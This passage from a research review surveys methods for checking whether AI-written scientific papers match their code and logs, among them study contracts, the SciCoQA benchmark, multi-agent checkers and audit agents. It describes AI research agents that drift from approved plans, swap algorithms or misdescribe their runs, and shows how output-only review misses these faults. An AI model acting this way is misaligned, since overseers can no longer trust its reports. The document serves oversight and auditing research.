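*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, an October proposal (Waks and Glocker, 2026), would require a person's approval before the contract. Its "study contract" fixes the question, the data, the conditions to compare, the metrics, the list of expected runs and the evidence each claim will need. It also states which changes the agent may make on its own, so that it can still adapt to what it finds. After approval, any other change requires a new approval or a label marking the work as exploratory.

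The contract is meant to catch what Waks and Glocker call binding drift, where a person approves one plan and a later edit makes the computer execute another. Each stage, from the approved plan to the recorded observations, has a digital fingerprint that reveals tampering. The fingerprints cannot show whether the software translated the plan into code correctly or whether the observations are true, and Waks and Glocker say both need separate checks.

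Their main argument for approval in advance is about missing items. Suppose a submitted folder lacks a results file that would be required under one plan but optional under another. Even a very capable reviewer who sees only the folder cannot tell whether the study is complete, because the evidence is the same in both cases.

In a small test that fits this argument, Waks and Glocker made eight pairs of study folders, one sound and one with a planted fault, and showed each folder separately to 18 language models. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the folder, such as unequal training budgets for two methods, and between 16 and 18 models flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions. Two models noticed a missing description of how the data had been split, and one noticed a missing results file. A simple program caught all eight faults, but it had the approved plan and a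 rule written for each fault. The models had neither and were told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The test therefore can't show that the program is the better checker, and Waks and Glocker don't claim that it does.

A study contract compares the run with the plan, not the paper with the code. An agent that swaps one algorithm for another and describes the swap accurately has broken the contract without creating a method-code mismatch. Even if the agent follows the contract, it can still misdescribe its work afterwards unless someone also checks the text. Waks and Glocker have built only parts of the system, and they did not test whether research agents drift from approved plans or whether enforcing a contract would lead to better research.

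## How reliably people and models find the gap

Every rate in the audits so far depends on how well a human or automated inspector notices mismatches. FabScore's detections were almost always right, but nobody measured how many faults it missed, and ReAgent both missed faulty repositories and flagged sound ones. To measure both kinds of error, researchers need papers whose mismatches they already know. The largest such collection comes from human-written papers.

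### Known discrepancies in human-written papers

Baumgärtner and Gurevych drew the real cases in their dataset, SciCoQA, from GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. They gathered 10,636 problem reports that users had posted on GitHub about 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a discrepancy, and the researchers read these and kept 59. GPT-5 searched 171 reproduction attempts and found 132 candidates, of which the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked these 124 cases against the original papers and code, and people decided the cases where the two models differed. This left 92 discrepancies, 42 from GitHub and 50 from reproduction attempts, across 72 papers.

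To get more cases, including some from fields such as physics and statistics, the researchers had GPT-5 edit the code of 204 other papers so that it no longer matched the text. This produced 543 artificial discrepancies. A typical edit removed about three lines and added about two, in a single file.

In the test, a model receives a paper and its code and lists every discrepancy it finds. A second model checks whether the list includes the known discrepancy.

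| Model | Real discrepancies found (of 92) | Artificial ones found (of 543) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |

These figures come from the newest version of the paper; the first version gave 45.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 may have had an advantage on the artificial discrepancies because it created them, but other models also found those cases easier. The eight best models averaged 40% on real discrepancies and 53% on artificial ones, so a test that uses artificial discrepancies can overstate how well an inspector finds real ones.

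Two further results suggest that AI-written papers could be harder to check. When the researchers withheld the paper and supplied only the code, the same eight models still found 21% of the real discrepancies. Comments and instructions in the code explain part of this, but the models may also have memorized well-known papers during training. They would not have memorized a new AI-written paper. Long inputs also made discrepancies harder to find. GPT-5 found 78% of them when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of its input, and 51% when some of it came after 131,000.

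### A layer that can only shrink its signal

One real case in SciCoQA is the network layer mentioned in the first section. The network is meant to work with many different weightings of its loss terms, so the chosen weights, λ, also control how each layer behaves. Small networks turn λ into a scale σ and a shift μ, which the layer applies to its signal f. The code adds a step by passing both numbers through the sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose output always lies between 0 and 1:

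described: new signal = σ · f + μ

in the code: new signal = s(σ) · f + s(μ)

With f = 3, σ = 2 and μ = −1, the described layer returns 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. In the code, s(2) is about 0.88 and s(−1) about 0.27, so the result is 0.88 × 3 + 0.27 ≈ 2.9. For f = 3, the code's output always stays between 0 and 4, whereas the described layer could return any number. The layer in the code also cannot return its input unchanged, because that would need a scale of exactly 1 and a shift of 0, and s never reaches either value.

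Other layers may compensate, so the network could still perform well. But anyone who rebuilt it from the paper would train a different network, and might blame their own work if the results differed. The mismatch is easy to miss because someone who checks the code for a scale and a shift will find both.

### Searching in both directions

Baumgärtner and Gurevych classify the sigmoid as a paper omission, meaning the paper leaves out something important in the code. Of the 92 real discrepancies, 29 are paper omissions and 12 are code omissions, where the code lacks a step the paper describes. The other 51 are differences, where both contain the step but in different forms. Paper omissions are the hardest to find. Across real and artificial cases combined, GPT-5 found 52% of them, compared with 70% of code omissions and 68% of differences.

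The direction of the search explains much of this. An inspector who starts with the paper can look in the code for each item the paper describes. This would expose the missing `new_loss` in the constructed example from the first section, but it would overlook the "quality gate" in submission 197 to Agents4Science, which the paper apparently doesn't describe. An inspector who starts with the code can pick out notable pieces and look for their descriptions in the paper. This would find the quality gate but not the missing `new_loss`, because there is no code to start from. Either search could find a substituted algorithm.

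*Dude* assigns the two searches to separate agents. Its developers found that each search produces its own kind of false alarm:

- From paper to code, the checker reads too much into a general sentence. If a paper says only that the inputs are normalised, the checker may assume one formula and object when the code uses another.
- From code to paper, the checker reports details that no reader would expect in the paper. Code that stores numbers at low precision is essential to a paper on compressing models, but usually irrelevant to one on a new network design.

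To prevent the first kind, an agent with access to the paper compares each objection with the text and supplies more exact wording. A code agent then judges the match again. To prevent the second kind, the system filters out code that matters little to the paper's contribution. The developers tested the system on SciCoQA's real cases, using GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

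| Method | Known discrepancies found (of 92) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 (58.7%) | 5 | 91.5% |
| One agent told to search both ways | 59 (64.1%) | 11 | 84.3% |
| Several agents, both ways, no safeguards | 69 (75.0%) | 24 | 74.2% |
| *Dude* | 74 (80.4%) | 5 | 93.7% |

The improvement over a single agent was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points on average across four models.

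The 80.4% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the developers examined the effect of design choices, such as the number of negotiation rounds, on the same 92 cases used for the final score. They also used a different judging model from Baumgärtner and Gurevych, so the rise from GPT-5's 41.3% to the single agent's 58.7% may not be due to GPT-5.4 alone. On 20 recent conference papers outside SciCoQA, *Dude* reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones, compared with 29 and three for the single agent. This supports *Dude*'s gain over the single agent, but recall cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain.

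### Why there is no rate for human papers

SciCoQA includes only discrepancies that somebody reported. A repository with no reported discrepancy may match its paper, or nobody may have compared the two. The 59 cases from 1,890 repositories are therefore not an error rate. The 50 cases from 171 reproduction attempts are not one either, because the people reproducing the papers were not necessarily looking for every discrepancy.

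People also leave many discrepancies unreported. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the additional discrepancies that three models had listed for 20 of the papers. Including the valid ones brought the total to 129, or more than six per paper, while the real part of SciCoQA averages 1.3. But all 20 papers were in the dataset because they had at least one known discrepancy, so six per paper is not typical of human research either. The 45 discrepancies in 20 conference papers come closer to a typical rate, although *Dude*'s developers selected those papers themselves and do not say how many had no discrepancy.

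SciCoQA and the audits of AI-written papers also define and count mismatches differently. A fair comparison would need random samples of human-written and AI-written papers from the same field, all checked by the same inspector using the same definition. AI-written papers plausibly have more mismatches than human-written ones, but nobody has measured the difference.

### What code and logs add

Reviewers often see only the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much that limits an automated auditor. They assembled 200 AI-run projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without:

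- choosing unsuitable benchmarks;
- letting test data leak into training;
- using metrics in a misleading way;
- reporting only the runs that did best on the test data.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code and logs as well.

| | Paper only | Paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
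| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. With the code and logs, it did much better but still flagged three in ten sound projects.

All four faults concern experimental practice, not whether the text matches the code. For example, a paper can accurately describe an unsuitable benchmark. The leakage cases come closest to a mismatch. The researchers created them by editing the code so that the training data included the test data, then changing the logs to fit, but they do not mention changing the papers. If a paper still described separate datasets, it contradicted its code, and a reader could not have found this from the text alone. The extra material helped most with leakage, raising correct verdicts from 45.5% to 80.0%.

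The results do not show whether the code or the logs mattered more, because the published comparison never includes one without the other. The auditor also knew which fault to look for in each project, which is easier than searching a paper for any possible mismatch.

### Eight researchers and 36 planted errors

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave people a similar task. Their research system records every step of a run, and an "audit agent" built on a language model can search those records and the code to answer questions about the run. The researchers generated a paper about a run on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted 36 errors in the paper that misrepresented the code or the logs.

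Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code. The other four also received the saved records and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

One participant asked the agent to audit the methods and learned that the paper stated a different numerical precision from the one in the code. Another doubted the agent's claim of a statistical error and pointed to a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim. Findings that matched no planted error could still be correct, because a generated paper can contain other mistakes.

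The ratio of 14 to 1 is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. Each group had four people, so one unusually skilled participant could change an average considerably, and everyone reviewed the same paper. The researchers had also removed the errors they considered easy, some of which the group without the agent might have found. That group had no saved records and was not allowed to use any AI tool, so the study cannot separate the benefit of this audit agent from that of the records or of any coding assistant a reviewer might already use. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

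Even with the agent, participants found fewer than a tenth of the planted errors on average. An hour is short for a paper with a large codebase, but many reviewers would not spend longer on the code.

The team also tested an automated auditor on 50 claims from a report, half of them altered. Its F1 score was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. Records from other systems were less useful when the evidence was scattered. In one case, a report overstated data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file that held the true value.

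### False alarms on code that passes its tests

An inspector can find almost every fault by objecting to almost everything, as Static-Audit did with the AutoSOTA repositories. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured this problem on scientific programs from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps and supplies numerical tests written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code for the steps. GPT-5.6 Terra then inspected 81 programs that failed their tests and 150 that passed, with access to the description and the code but not the tests. A program counted as flagged if any reading produced a serious objection.

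| Task given to the auditor | Readings | Failing programs flagged | Passing programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The single step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| The single step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

In the first version, the auditor sometimes objected that code for one step did not solve the whole problem. Describing that step as the task nearly halved the flags on passing programs, but it also reduced detection somewhat. An auditor of AI-written papers can make the same mistake if it sees only part of a project, which may have happened with the AutoResearchClaw solvers whose helper files were missing.

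Reading the code more often also produces more false warnings, which someone then has to dismiss. If ten of 100 programs were faulty, then at the rates in the table, reading each program once would produce about six correct warnings and 18 false ones, while reading each eight times would produce about seven correct and 32 false.

Some of these false alarms may be correct warnings in a search for method-code mismatches, because a program can pass a test without following its description. Dong read 20 of the flags on passing programs. Some identified real differences between the code and the text, while others came from contradictions in the benchmark's instructions. Dong did not establish how many flags were justified, so the 36% cannot be read as the false-alarm rate for mismatches.

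In a second experiment, Dong tested mechanical checks on reports built from the output of correct programs, with errors planted in them. Software that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 reports whose text, results file and log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one, it calculated a KL divergence of 1 where the report gave 1,000. A substituted algorithm can leave equally consistent records, so a person or model has to read the code to find it.

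The model also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be clean. Eight of those flags were correct, because Dong had accidentally introduced faults while building the test. A person has to read each objection and its evidence to tell the correct flags from the false ones.

### What to record for each mismatch

An objection is much easier to check when the inspector has recorded where the evidence is. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a feedback system for unfinished papers, gives a good example from an Agents4Science submission about finding catalysts. The submission says it uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn descriptions of materials into lists of 768 numbers. Three files in the code instead select a general-purpose model that produces lists of 384. Anyone with the folder can confirm the mismatch in a minute.

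A reader needs four things from the inspector: the quoted sentence, the line of code, evidence that the line ran in the reported experiment, and an explanation of how the mismatch affects the paper's claim. The table gives all four for this case and for the Jr. AI Scientist paper on detecting training data.

| Record | Catalyst paper | Training-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence or formula in the paper | "encoded using SciBERT into 768-dimensional vectors" | Each token's weight includes a multi-scale factor |
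| Place in the code | `embedding_indexing.py`, line 21; `rag_retrieval.py`, line 33; `pipeline_config.yaml`, line 9 | The optional multi-scale function |
| Evidence from the reported run | None cited | The developers' note that the run did not use the function |
| Effect on the claim | No support for crediting SciBERT; effect on the results unknown | Multi-scale analysis contributed nothing to the reported gain |

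The third row usually takes the most work because it needs a record that links the code and its settings to the reported number. When a component is missing, there is no line to cite, so the record should list the names the inspector searched for and the files they searched. *PaperDoctor* partly does this when it notes that no file in the catalyst code imports SciBERT.

For the last row, the inspector should name the claim and say whether it fails, becomes narrower or stays the same. In the network layer with the sigmoid, the reported scores may still be valid even though the formula needs correcting. If the effect is unclear, the most direct test is to change the code to match the paper and rerun the experiment.
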